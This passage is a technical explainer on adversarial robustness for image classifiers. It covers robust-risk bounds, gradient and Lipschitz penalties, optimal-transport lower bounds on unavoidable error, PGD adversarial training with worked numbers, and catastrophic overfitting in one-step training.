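Developers can minimise this expression directly, without searching for attacks. It also gives the exact robust risk of a linear classifier trained with ERM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images attacked within an l_infinity limit of 0.25.

With three or more classes, one can apply the worst fall to each rival separately and add up the results:

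worst-case loss ≤ ln(1 + sum over rivals j of exp(−(z_y − z_j) + ε‖w_y − w_j‖_q))

This is only an upper bound, because a single perturbation has to work against all the rivals. Take a two-pixel image where each pixel can change by at most 0.1 and "cat" leads both "dog" and "fox" by 2. The cat weights exceed the dog weights by 10 at both pixels. They exceed the fox weights by 10 at the first pixel and fall short by 10 at the second. Darkening both pixels by 0.1 removes the lead over "dog" but leaves the lead over "fox" at 2. To remove the lead over "fox", the adversary would have to darken the first pixel and brighten the second. The clean loss is 0.24, the true worst case is 0.76, and the bound is 1.10.

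The dual norm in these formulas resembles ordinary weight regularisation, which adds a multiple of the size of the weights to the training loss. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) concludes that, for linear classifiers, adversarial training essentially penalises the dual norm of the weights. However, weight regularisation adds the same amount whatever the margins are, while the robust penalty is inside the logarithm, so its effect on the loss depends on the margin. The table shows this effect for two classes and a worst shift of 1.93.

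| Clean margin | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.02 | 5.93 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0023 | 0.002 |

The penalty is almost the full 1.93 for an image that the classifier already gets badly wrong, and almost zero for one with a wide margin. Larger weights don't always increase the robust loss. Doubling all the logits doubles the difference between the margin and the worst shift, which lowers the robust loss if the margin is larger than the shift and raises it if the margin is smaller.

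Goodfellow and colleagues observed this contrast on MNIST, where adversarial training worked well with epsilon at 0.25, but an l_1 penalty on the first layer's weights with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with over 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not help it generalise. Goodfellow and colleagues add that the robust penalty may not fade if a model can't fit its data well, in which case adversarial training makes the fit worse.

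### Deep networks and the input gradient

Because deep networks are nearly linear over short distances, the dual-norm formula also works for them as an approximation. Replacing the loss by its tangent at x gives the single-image version of the formula that Bai and colleagues derived for the infinity-Wasserstein ball:

worst-case loss ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇_x L(θ, x, y)‖_q

where ∇_x L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. To first order, then, robust training is ERM plus a penalty on the size of this gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images amounts to the same penalty at half the weight. For l_2 attacks this gives "double backpropagation", a method that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

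With random noise, the gradient term averages to zero, leaving a term that depends on the curvature of the loss and the square of the noise size. In the two-class example with a margin of 1, randomly adding or subtracting 8/255 in each input coordinate raises the average loss by about 0.0001, whereas the worst perturbation raises it by 0.95. Training on noisy copies therefore barely penalises the weights that an adversary would exploit.

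The gradient approximation becomes less accurate as ε grows. Even for the linear classifier, it predicts an increase in loss of 0.52 at a margin of 1 and 0.035 at a margin of 4, while the true increases are 0.95 and 0.10. It underestimates them because cross-entropy is nearly flat at confident predictions and gets steeper as the margin shrinks. A deep network's output can also curve sharply within the ball, in which case a small gradient at the training images is weak evidence about the worst-case loss nearby. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that first-order predictions closely matched their experiments, and that gradient penalties gave some protection against iterated attacks.

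For years, gradient penalties did much worse than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, traced much of the gap to the activation function. The input gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, which makes a penalty on that gradient hard to minimise by gradient descent. They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet with ReLU and with GeLU, a smooth alternative. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with an l_infinity limit of 4/255.

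| ResNet-50 activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 30.00% | 32.64% |

They then applied the penalty to a Swin Transformer, a larger network with smooth activations. Its accuracy under the same attack was 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy was about the same, at 77.78% and 77.20%, and the penalty needed only about 60% of the computation. The gap in accuracy under attack was 0.42 percentage points at a limit of 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255, as expected if the approximation worsens with distance. The adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255, however, and might have done better at the smaller limits if trained at those limits. Misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the result, because AutoAttack includes attacks that don't rely on the network's gradients. The first-order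 term therefore seems to account for most of what adversarial training achieves at these small limits, if the network is smooth.

### Lipschitz regularisation

A gradient penalty controls how steep the loss is at the training images. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate at which the loss changes anywhere, per unit of distance in the chosen norm. Moving an input by at most ε can't raise the loss by more than ε times this constant, so

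robust risk ≤ standard risk + ε · Lip(L)

Unlike the gradient approximation, this bound is always valid, but it may be far too high. Lipschitz regularisation adds the Lipschitz constant to the training loss or limits the constant through the network's design.

*Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020) shows that the right-hand side also bounds the worst expected loss over an order-1 Wasserstein ball, where the adversary can move inputs by at most ε on average. The two are equal if the loss is convex in the input. Cross-entropy is convex for linear classifiers, and with two classes its Lipschitz constant is the dual norm of w_y − w_j. Ordinary training with a penalty on that norm is therefore exactly robust training against this adversary.

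The ordinary weight penalty doesn't fade at wide margins because the adversary's budget limits only the average perturbation. The adversary can leave nearly all the probability mass in place and move a tiny share very far, to where the classifier is badly wrong and the loss rises at its full rate. Pixel values are bounded, so for images the penalty overstates even this adversary's power.

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) studies the same kind of adversary with the 0-1 loss, which isn't convex. For two-class linear classifiers, the problem becomes weight regularisation plus a "ramp" loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example and falls linearly to 0 as a correctly classified example gets further from the boundary. On a finite dataset with a small enough radius, the solution is a maximum-margin classifier. Among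 the classifiers with the fewest training errors, it keeps the correctly classified examples furthest from the boundary.

For deep networks, the loss isn't convex in the input, and the equality becomes an upper bound. Cranko, Shi and colleagues bounded the gap using a measure of how far the loss is from being convex. They also compared the two sides of the bound on 100 randomly generated kernel classifiers with MNIST images and found them close. This is weak evidence about trained deep networks, whose exact Lipschitz constants are NP-hard to compute.

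In *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness*, Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018) bound a deep network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the largest stretching factors of its layers. Ten layers that each stretch some direction by a factor of 2 give a bound of 1,024, even if no single direction is stretched by all ten. They suggest keeping each layer's factor below 1 so that the product can't grow with depth. Later work develops this approach into networks with guarantees.

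Hein and Andriushchenko object to using a single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space. A good robust classifier is nearly flat around typical images and changes sharply between classes, so the sharp transitions determine its global constant. They instead use a local constant, the largest dual norm within the ball of the difference between the gradients of the true class's logit and a rival's. For networks with one hidden layer, their bounds on the local constant were up to eight times smaller than those on the global one. Training with a penalty on these gradient differences increased the guaranteed radius and the size of the perturbations that attacks needed, with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

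## How low can the robust risk of any K-class classifier go?

Even a perfect training method might leave some robust risk, because the data can make errors unavoidable. Suppose a cat image and a dog image are so close that their perturbation balls overlap. An adversary can then turn either of them into the same image in the overlap. Whatever label a classifier gives that image, it is wrong for at least one of the two originals. Such unavoidable errors set a lower bound on the robust risk of any classifier, here always measured with the 0-1 loss.

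### The formula for two classes

Two balls of radius ε overlap exactly when their centres are at most 2ε apart, because the midpoint then lies in both. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use this to find the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach on two equally likely classes:

lowest robust error = (1 − D)/2

D is a transport cost between the two classes. A transport plan pairs all the probability mass of one class with the mass of the other. It pays 1 per unit of mass for pairs more than 2ε apart and nothing for closer pairs, and D is the cost of the cheapest plan. (The infinity-Wasserstein ball also involves transport, but there the adversary moves each class to nearby inputs instead of pairing it with the other class.)

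Suppose a dataset has four cat images and four dog images, all equally likely. The ball around cat 1 overlaps the balls around dogs 1 and 2, the ball around cat 2 overlaps the ball around dog 3, and no other cat and dog balls overlap. An optimal plan pairs cat 1 with dog 1 and cat 2 with dog 3, which leaves two of the four pairs without an overlap. D is therefore 2/4, and the lowest robust error is (1 − 0.5)/2, or 25%. A classifier that gets cats 1 and 2 wrong and the other six images right has this error. The three overlaps force only two errors because an error on cat 1 resolves both of the overlaps that involve it.

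The lower bound is easy to prove. The free pairs hold a share 1 − D of the mass, and a classifier gets at most one member of each pair right, so it must be wrong on at least (1 − D)/2 of the mass. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves this bound. For finite datasets, their result is essentially König's theorem from graph theory: the largest number of conflicting pairs with no image in common equals the smallest number of images whose removal ends every conflict.

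### Many classes and the conflict hypergraph

With three or more classes, considering pairs of examples is not enough, because several balls can share a point. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, record all the overlaps in a conflict hypergraph. Its vertices are the labelled examples. A hyperedge is any set of examples from different classes whose balls share at least one point, and a single example also counts as a hyperedge.

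They allow randomised classifiers, which assign each input a probability for every class and draw the label at random. The adversary knows the probabilities but has to choose its perturbation before the draw. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. (A neural network that outputs softmax probabilities but always predicts the highest-scoring class is deterministic.)

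Let p_v be the probability of example v, and q_v the lowest probability that the classifier gives the correct label anywhere in v's ball. The best classifier solves a linear program:

maximise the sum of p_v · q_v over all examples

subject to q_v ≥ 0 and, for every hyperedge, the sum of q_v over its examples ≤ 1

The lowest robust risk is 1 minus this maximum. The constraint holds because the class probabilities at the common point sum to 1, and the class of each example v in the hyperedge must have probability at least q_v there. Conversely, some classifier achieves any values that meet the constraints. At each input, this classifier gives each class the largest q_v among the examples of that class whose balls contain the input. These probabilities sum to at most 1, and the remainder can go to any class.

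Every linear program has a dual, and here the dual describes the adversary's strategy. It puts a weight z_e on each hyperedge e:

minimise the sum of z_e over all hyperedges

subject to z_e ≥ 0 and, for every example v, the sum of z_e over the hyperedges containing v ≥ p_v

The adversary picks one common point for each hyperedge and moves examples to these points at random, in proportion to the weights. At the point for hyperedge e, the classifier can correctly classify at most z_e of the mass. The smallest total weight equals the largest probability of correct classification, so neither the adversary nor the classifier can improve on its solution.

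### Three equally likely images

Suppose the data consist of one cat, one dog and one fox, each with probability 1/3. The table gives the highest probability of being right under attack.

| Which balls overlap | Best deterministic classifier | Best randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and dog only | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Every pair, but no point is in all three | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| All three share a point | 1/3 | 1/3 |

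In the third row, a deterministic classifier can protect only one image, because any two conflict. A randomised classifier can choose cat or dog with equal probability where their balls overlap, and do the same in the other two overlaps, so each image gets its correct label at least half the time. The adversary's best reply is to send each image to its two overlaps equally often, which puts a weight of 1/6 on each pair, for a total of 1/2. If all three balls share a point, the adversary sends all three images there, and no classifier can be right more than a third of the time.

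Dai and colleagues call the values in the last two rows the optimal loss, but these values are probabilities of being correct. The lowest robust risks are therefore 1/2 and 2/3.

Randomising helps only if no class dominates. If the cat had probability 0.6, always answering "cat" would beat the coin tosses. Randomising never helps with two classes, because the best deterministic classifier is as good as any randomised one. With more classes, finding the best deterministic classifier means finding the set of examples with the largest total weight that contains no conflicting pair, which is NP-hard.

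The third row also depends on the norm. In l_2, the ε-balls around three equidistant images overlap only in pairs if the images are between about 1.73ε and 2ε apart. This can't happen in l_infinity, because the balls are boxes with parallel sides, and boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point. Randomising can still help in l_infinity, but only with a longer loop of conflicts. If five equally likely images form a ring and each ball overlaps only its two neighbours, a deterministic classifier can protect only two of the five images, while one that tosses coins is right half the time.

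### Transport between K classes

The linear program needs a finite list of examples. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, solve the problem for continuous distributions too. They start from the adversary, who has one pile of probability mass for each class and can move all of it by up to ε. The adversary tries to stack the piles on top of one another. At each place, the best classifier names the class with the most mass there, so its overall probability of being right is the total mass of the smallest distribution λ that covers every moved pile:

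lowest robust risk = 1 − (smallest possible total mass of λ)

Finding the lowest possible robust risk can be rewritten as a multimarginal transport problem. An ordinary transport plan pairs points from two distributions, while a multimarginal plan groups points from K distributions. In groups with fewer than K points, a placeholder stands in for each missing point. For two classes, the problem reduces to the earlier pairing formula.

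The transport version also covers other adversaries, including those limited only in their average movement. Its solution gives an optimal attack and, under some technical conditions, a matching optimal classifier. It also shows that the adversary can build a worst-case attack from groups of at most K data points, however large the dataset is.

An adversary can sometimes do more damage by merging points in pairs than in larger groups. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six equally likely points, two from each of three classes. Three points form an inner triangle, and each has a partner of a different class further out. At a moderate radius, the adversary can merge only the three inner points, which leaves four separate places, so the classifier can be right 4/6 of the time. At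 a slightly larger radius, the adversary does better by merging each inner point with its partner, which leaves three places and reduces the classifier's accuracy to half.

Multimarginal problems are NP-hard in general, so researchers usually ignore the larger groups. This restricts the adversary, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the robust risk. On 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, the 2024 paper found almost no difference between allowing pairs and allowing triples when the risk was below 30%. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting quadruples at an l_2 radius of 3, but including them did not change the bound. At a radius of 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs and almost three hours with triples.

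### How far apart are the classes in real datasets?

Dai and colleagues measured the l_2 distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. On MNIST, the class average ranged from 4.33 for the digit 1 to 7.07 for the digit 0. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 8.22 for deer to 10.91 for trucks. Two balls with the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 overlap only if their centres are within 1.0 of each other, so the ball around a typical image is far from overlapping one around an image of another class.

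Averages can hide a few very close pairs, and the lowest robust risk depends on those pairs. The conflicts are also spread unevenly across pairs of classes. On MNIST at a radius of 3, the digit pairs 4/9 and 7/9 had much higher unavoidable errors than any other pair. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4, birds and deer had the highest unavoidable error.

The next table gives the lowest robust risk that Dai and colleagues computed for three MNIST digits, 1, 4 and 7. Random guessing would give a risk of about 67%. An l_2 radius of 3 lets an adversary turn nine black pixels fully white.

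| l_2 radius | All training images | 1,000 training images per digit | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
| 4 | not reported | 40.83% | 39.87% |

For all ten classes, the reported bound is 0 at radii 1.52 and 2.0 on MNIST and at radii 1.0 and 2.0 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST bound at 2.0 must be rounded, because the three MNIST digits in the table already conflict slightly at that radius. At small radii, the bound for randomised classifiers almost matched an error rate that some deterministic classifier can achieve, so randomising would reduce error very little.

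Under l_infinity, Bhagoji and colleagues found classes 3 and 7 of each dataset so well separated that they left the results to an appendix. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim computed approximate bounds for four classes at a time. On CIFAR-10 the risk rose similarly under l_2 and l_infinity, but on MNIST the l_infinity risk changed abruptly as the radius grew. This is probably because MNIST pixels are almost all black or white. Two images of different digits nearly always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so the l_infinity balls around them don't meet until the radius is close to 0.5, when nearly all such pairs meet at once.

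### The gap to trained networks

Trained networks don't come close to these bounds, so better training may still reduce robust risk. Bhagoji and colleagues trained networks adversarially to separate class 3 from class 7 and compared their error under an l_2 attack with the lowest possible error on the same images. The gap between the two errors widened as the radius grew. Beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, training no longer converged.

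The gap was much larger with more classes. Dai and colleagues used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At a radius where the lowest possible risk was close to 0, the network's error under attack was around 60%, little better than guessing. These were training images, so the gap can't come from a failure to generalise. The attack may have missed some successful perturbations, in which case the true gap is even larger.

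Dai and colleagues tried larger networks, which helped at a radius of 1 but generally not at larger radii. They also removed the images that even the optimal classifier can't fully protect, in case these were disrupting training. At a radius of 3, this raised the error on the full training set from 57% to 64%. Overlapping balls therefore don't explain most of the error. Dai and colleagues suggest that the networks may be unable to represent a good enough classifier, or that training fails to find one.

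They also looked up the best networks with proofs of robustness as of 2023. On MNIST, these had an error of 27% at a radius of 1.52 and 44% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, the error was 60% at 1.0 and 80% at 2.0. Comparing these figures with a bound of about 0 is less direct, because such figures normally come from test images and count every image without a proof as an error.

### From the training set to the population

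A bound computed on a training set is exact for that set, so no classifier of any kind can have a lower robust risk on those images. But it tends to underestimate the lowest robust risk possible on the whole population of images. Averaged over random training sets, the best classifier for the population has the same robust risk on the training set as on the population. The best classifier for each training set does at least as well on that set, so the average bound can't exceed the population optimum. Consistent with this, the bounds in the MNIST table are higher with all the training images, about 6,000 per digit, than with 1,000.

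A high bound is therefore informative. Replacing one of n images changes the bound by at most 1/n, so chance has little effect on a bound computed from thousands of images. At a radius of 3, the lowest possible robust risk on the population of images of the three digits is probably close to 11% or higher.

A bound of 0 is much weaker evidence, as a case with a known population shows. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the problem for two equally likely classes whose features follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ. If the features are independent with variance 1, an l_infinity adversary can shrink each feature's mean towards zero by up to ε. The lowest robust error is then the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the l_2 length of the shrunken mean vector. A linear classifier achieves this error.

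Suppose one feature has a mean of 2, another 100 have a mean of 0.2, and ε is 0.2. The adversary can reduce the mean of the strong feature to 1.8 and the means of the 100 weak ones to 0, so the lowest robust error is 3.6%. But two training examples from different classes conflict only if they differ by at most 0.4 in each of the 101 features, which has a probability below 1 in 10^60. Any realistic training set would therefore give a lower bound of 0, although no classifier can get below 3.6% on the population.

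The same could be true of CIFAR-10. To achieve the bound, a classifier only has to label the balls around the training images correctly, and the linear program doesn't constrain it elsewhere. A better reason to expect a low optimum at the usual radii is that every image may have one true label that stays the same throughout its ball. If so, balls with different labels can't overlap, and a classifier that always gave the true label would have a robust risk of 0. People can check that assumption by looking at perturbed images, but a calculation on the training set can't confirm it.

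## How is a neural network trained on the objective?

Robust training has one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the perturbation of each image that maximises the loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to minimise the loss on the perturbed images. Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for deep networks, so adversarial training approximates the solution with an attack, which is rerun for every batch.

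### The algorithm

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step to raise the loss and then projects the result back into the ball. The name comes from minimisation, although the steps here follow the gradient upward. The list below follows the code in *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI systems can invent better machine-learning methods.

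1. Draw a batch of labelled training images.
2. Start each image at a random point in its ball. For l_infinity, this means adding uniform noise of up to ε to every value.
3. With the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each perturbed image.
4. Move each image by a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
5. Project each image back into its ball, and clip its values to the valid range from 0 to 1.
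6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the attack has taken k steps.
7. Compute the loss on the final images with their original labels, and update the weights once by ordinary gradient descent.

The next batch starts again from clean images and fresh noise. The norm determines both the ascent step and the projection.

| Norm | Ascent step of size α | Projection, if the total change is too large |
|---|---|---|
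| l_infinity | move every value by α, following the sign of its gradient | clip each value's change to between −ε and ε |
| l_2 | move the image a distance α along the gradient | shrink the whole change to length ε |
| l_1 | move only the value with the largest gradient, by α | reduce every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until they sum to ε |

Each ascent step is the perturbation of size α that would increase the loss most if the loss were linear, as given by the dual-norm formula. Fixing the step size also lets the attack keep changing images that the network classifies confidently, where the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero.

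*On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack and Convergence of Adversarial Training* (Haldar and Song, 2023) describes what happens when the attack's steps become very small. In an l_infinity ball, a pixel value that reaches its limit stays there while the others keep changing. In an l_2 ball, the image moves along the surface until no direction on the surface raises the loss.

The l_1 norm is harder to work with. A ten-step attack that follows the table changes at most ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so in practice an attacker has to spread each step over several values and decide how many. The projection also erases small changes. To bring changes of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 into a ball of radius 1, it subtracts 0.25 from the first two and sets the third to zero. Large changes to single pixels also soon reach the limits of 0 and 1, and clipping leaves part of the allowed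 change unused. This problem doesn't arise with l_infinity, because the ball and the valid range are both boxes, and clipping to one after the other gives the exact projection onto their intersection.

### One PGD step with numbers

In the earlier two-pixel image, "cat" leads both "dog" and "fox" by 2, and each pixel can change by at most 0.1. Darkening the first pixel by 0.1 lowers both leads by 1. Darkening the second by 0.1 lowers the lead over "dog" by 1 but raises the lead over "fox" by 1.

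Suppose the random start has changed the pixels by −0.07 and −0.02. The lead is now 1.1 over "dog" and 1.5 over "fox", and the loss is 0.44. Its gradient is −3.57 at the first pixel and −0.71 at the second, so darkening either pixel raises the loss. A step of 0.04 gives changes of −0.11 and −0.06. The first is too large, so the projection clips it to −0.10. The loss is now 0.63. One more step takes both changes to −0.10, where the loss is 0.76, the true maximum.

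In an l_2 ball of radius 0.1, the same first step would give changes of −0.109 and −0.028, with the larger change where the gradient is larger. The l_2 length of this step is 0.113, which exceeds the radius, so the projection multiplies both changes by 0.1/0.113, giving −0.097 and −0.025.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, is a one-step attack that starts at the clean image and moves every value by the full ε. It finds the exact worst case for a two-class linear classifier, but falls short in the three-class example. At the clean image, darkening the second pixel raises the score for "dog" exactly as much as it lowers the score for "fox", so the loss gradient for that pixel is zero. FGSM therefore changes only the first pixel, and the loss reaches 0.55. A random start breaks the tie, so later steps can follow the gradient towards either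 "dog" or "fox".

The developer has to choose the step size α and the number of steps k so that the attack can cross enough of the ball. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by 20/255, which is more than the 16/255 width of a ball of radius 8/255. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses these settings, with a random start, for its standard CIFAR-10 training.

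### Danskin's theorem

The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although new weights would have a new worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which this does no harm. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one perturbed image and φ(θ) for its maximum over the ball. Suppose that the ball is closed and bounded, that g is differentiable in θ, and that this gradient varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then φ changes in any direction h at the rate

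φ′(θ; h) = max of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ*), over all worst perturbations δ*

If there is only one worst perturbation, φ is differentiable, and its gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, with that perturbation held fixed. A small change in the weights may shift the worst perturbation slightly, but this shift has no first-order effect on the loss because the perturbation already maximises it. Developers can therefore find the perturbation, hold it fixed and update the weights as usual.

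Real networks break these conditions in three ways. One is that ReLU and max-pooling units have kinks, so the gradient is not continuous. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume and that training will never land on one in practice. This is plausible but less certain than it sounds, because the logits are linear in the input between kinks. That makes the cross-entropy convex there, so exact maxima can only lie at corners, and some corners are kinks.

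The attack also doesn't find the exact maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concludes that the theorem therefore "does not strictly apply", but that adversarial training works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem applies to a smaller region in which the perturbation the attack found is the worst. The update then reduces the worst loss in that region, but the loss elsewhere in the ball could rise.

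The third problem is that several perturbations can tie for the highest loss. In the two-pixel example, darkening the first pixel gives a loss of 0.76 whether the second is darkened or brightened. Mądry and colleagues state that a gradient step computed at any one worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, φ. They prove that φ rises when the weights move along the gradient, but when there are ties, φ may not fall when the weights move the opposite way.

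Suppose that two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and that the loss gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 2) for the first and (1, −2) for the second. A step of 0.1 against the first gradient changes the weights by −0.1 and −0.2. This lowers the first loss by 0.5 but raises the second, and therefore the worst-case loss, by 0.3. A step of 0.1 against the average gradient, (1, 0), would lower both losses by 0.1. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 method based on this idea, Danskin's Descent Direction, which finds several adversarial examples per input and computes the best combination of their gradients.

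Ties between maximisers would matter less if the loss were convex in the weights. The gradient at any one maximiser would then be a subgradient, by the version of the theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), and subgradient methods with shrinking steps converge even though single steps can increase the loss. Neural network losses aren't convex in the weights, so the case for adversarial training is mainly empirical.

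### The 2017 experiments

Mądry and colleagues supplied much of the early evidence by training networks against l_infinity attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then testing them with stronger versions of the training attack. These tests were white-box, meaning the attacker could use the network's gradients.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Training attack | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2/255 |
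| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy under FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Robust accuracy under the training attack | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Robust accuracy under the strongest attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest MNIST attack took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, and the strongest CIFAR-10 attack took 20 steps. An ordinarily trained network of the same design was only 3.5% accurate under that attack. These robust accuracies are upper estimates, because a better attack might find more errors.

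The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of these rescaled the image and set everything below a threshold to zero. Changes to dark pixels therefore had no effect on the output unless the adversary could raise those pixels above the threshold. Thresholding suits images that are almost purely black and white, which helps explain why MNIST was so much easier than CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues also tried building such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled these networks on every test image.

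#### Are the maxima all about equally high?

PGD uses gradient ascent, so it could stop at a poor local maximum. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each image. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their final losses were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers. The loss dipped along the line between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

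*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* conjectures that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network trained against PGD would resist all such attacks. PGD runs from different random starts reached similar losses on each image, which explains why one start per image is usually enough in training. This similarity is weaker evidence that the runs came close to the true maximum loss, because they all used the same kind of search and could have missed the same isolated peaks, as the paper acknowledges.

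#### How large must the network be?

A boundary that separates whole balls can be much more complicated than one that separates their centres, so Mądry and colleagues expected robust classification to need larger networks. On MNIST they began with a network with 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and kept doubling its size. With ordinary training, the smallest networks learned to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell.

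One CIFAR-10 experiment compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. After adversarial training, the wider network's clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for the standard one. Under the 20-step attack, their accuracies were 45.8% and 43.7% respectively. The extra width thus recovered much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training but added only about two percentage points of robust accuracy.

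### What it costs

An ERM update needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each PGD step adds another pair of passes, so an update with k steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as an ERM update. That is 8 times as much for the 2017 CIFAR-10 recipe, 11 times with ten steps, and 41 times for the MNIST recipe. Zhang and colleagues measured a tenfold difference in training time, which is consistent with these estimates. Running the trained network takes no more computation than running an ordinary one.

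"Free" adversarial training saves computation by using each backward pass twice, once to update the perturbation and once to update the weights. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) credits this method to Ali Shafahi and others (2019). Replacing PGD with a single step also saves computation, reducing it to about twice that of ERM.

### One-step training and its collapse

Plain FGSM training failed against PGD in the 2017 experiments. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM images, but none of the images attacked with seven steps of PGD. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is a warning sign, because FGSM produces such a narrow set of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them, and they may even reveal the correct label.

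In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter revived one-step training by starting the attack from a random point in the ball. Teymourian and colleagues credit them with also identifying the failure now known as catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to almost zero while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high or rises. A random start can prevent this collapse, but not reliably.

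Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded catastrophic overfitting by training a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saving its weights every few dozen batches. Robust accuracy, measured on held-out images under a ten-step attack, fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). Most of the fall took only 75 batches. In one stretch of 100 batches, robust accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

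Over the same period, the cosine similarity between the one-step direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0. The training attack no longer pointed towards the harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on harmless images. Even a three-step attack gave a misleading result, with accuracy rising to 86%.

Pan also compared the collapsed weights with their running average, which changes more slowly and was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Gradient descent on the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the average.

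Teymourian and colleagues looked at the inputs instead of the weights. They took a collapsed network trained with FGSM steps of 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy stayed high for steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply for steps of 2/255. The network had learned to classify the inputs produced by the training attack, but not those between them and the original inputs. PGD finds these errors because it takes smaller steps.

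Two other explanations of the collapse concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsing network loses almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, with the training perturbation as the trigger. The backdoor explanation fits the 95.1% accuracy on FGSM images especially well, though all of these explanations could be true at once.

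### Remedies

Most remedies make the one-step perturbations more varied or keep the loss close to linear within the ball. N-FGSM (2022) starts from larger noise and doesn't clip the result to the ball. GradAlign (2020) adds a penalty when the input gradients at different points in the ball point in different directions. The table gives the robust accuracy of 18-layer residual networks under AutoAttack at an l_infinity limit of 8/255. The figures come from a benchmark that Pan co-wrote and from Pan's own runs.

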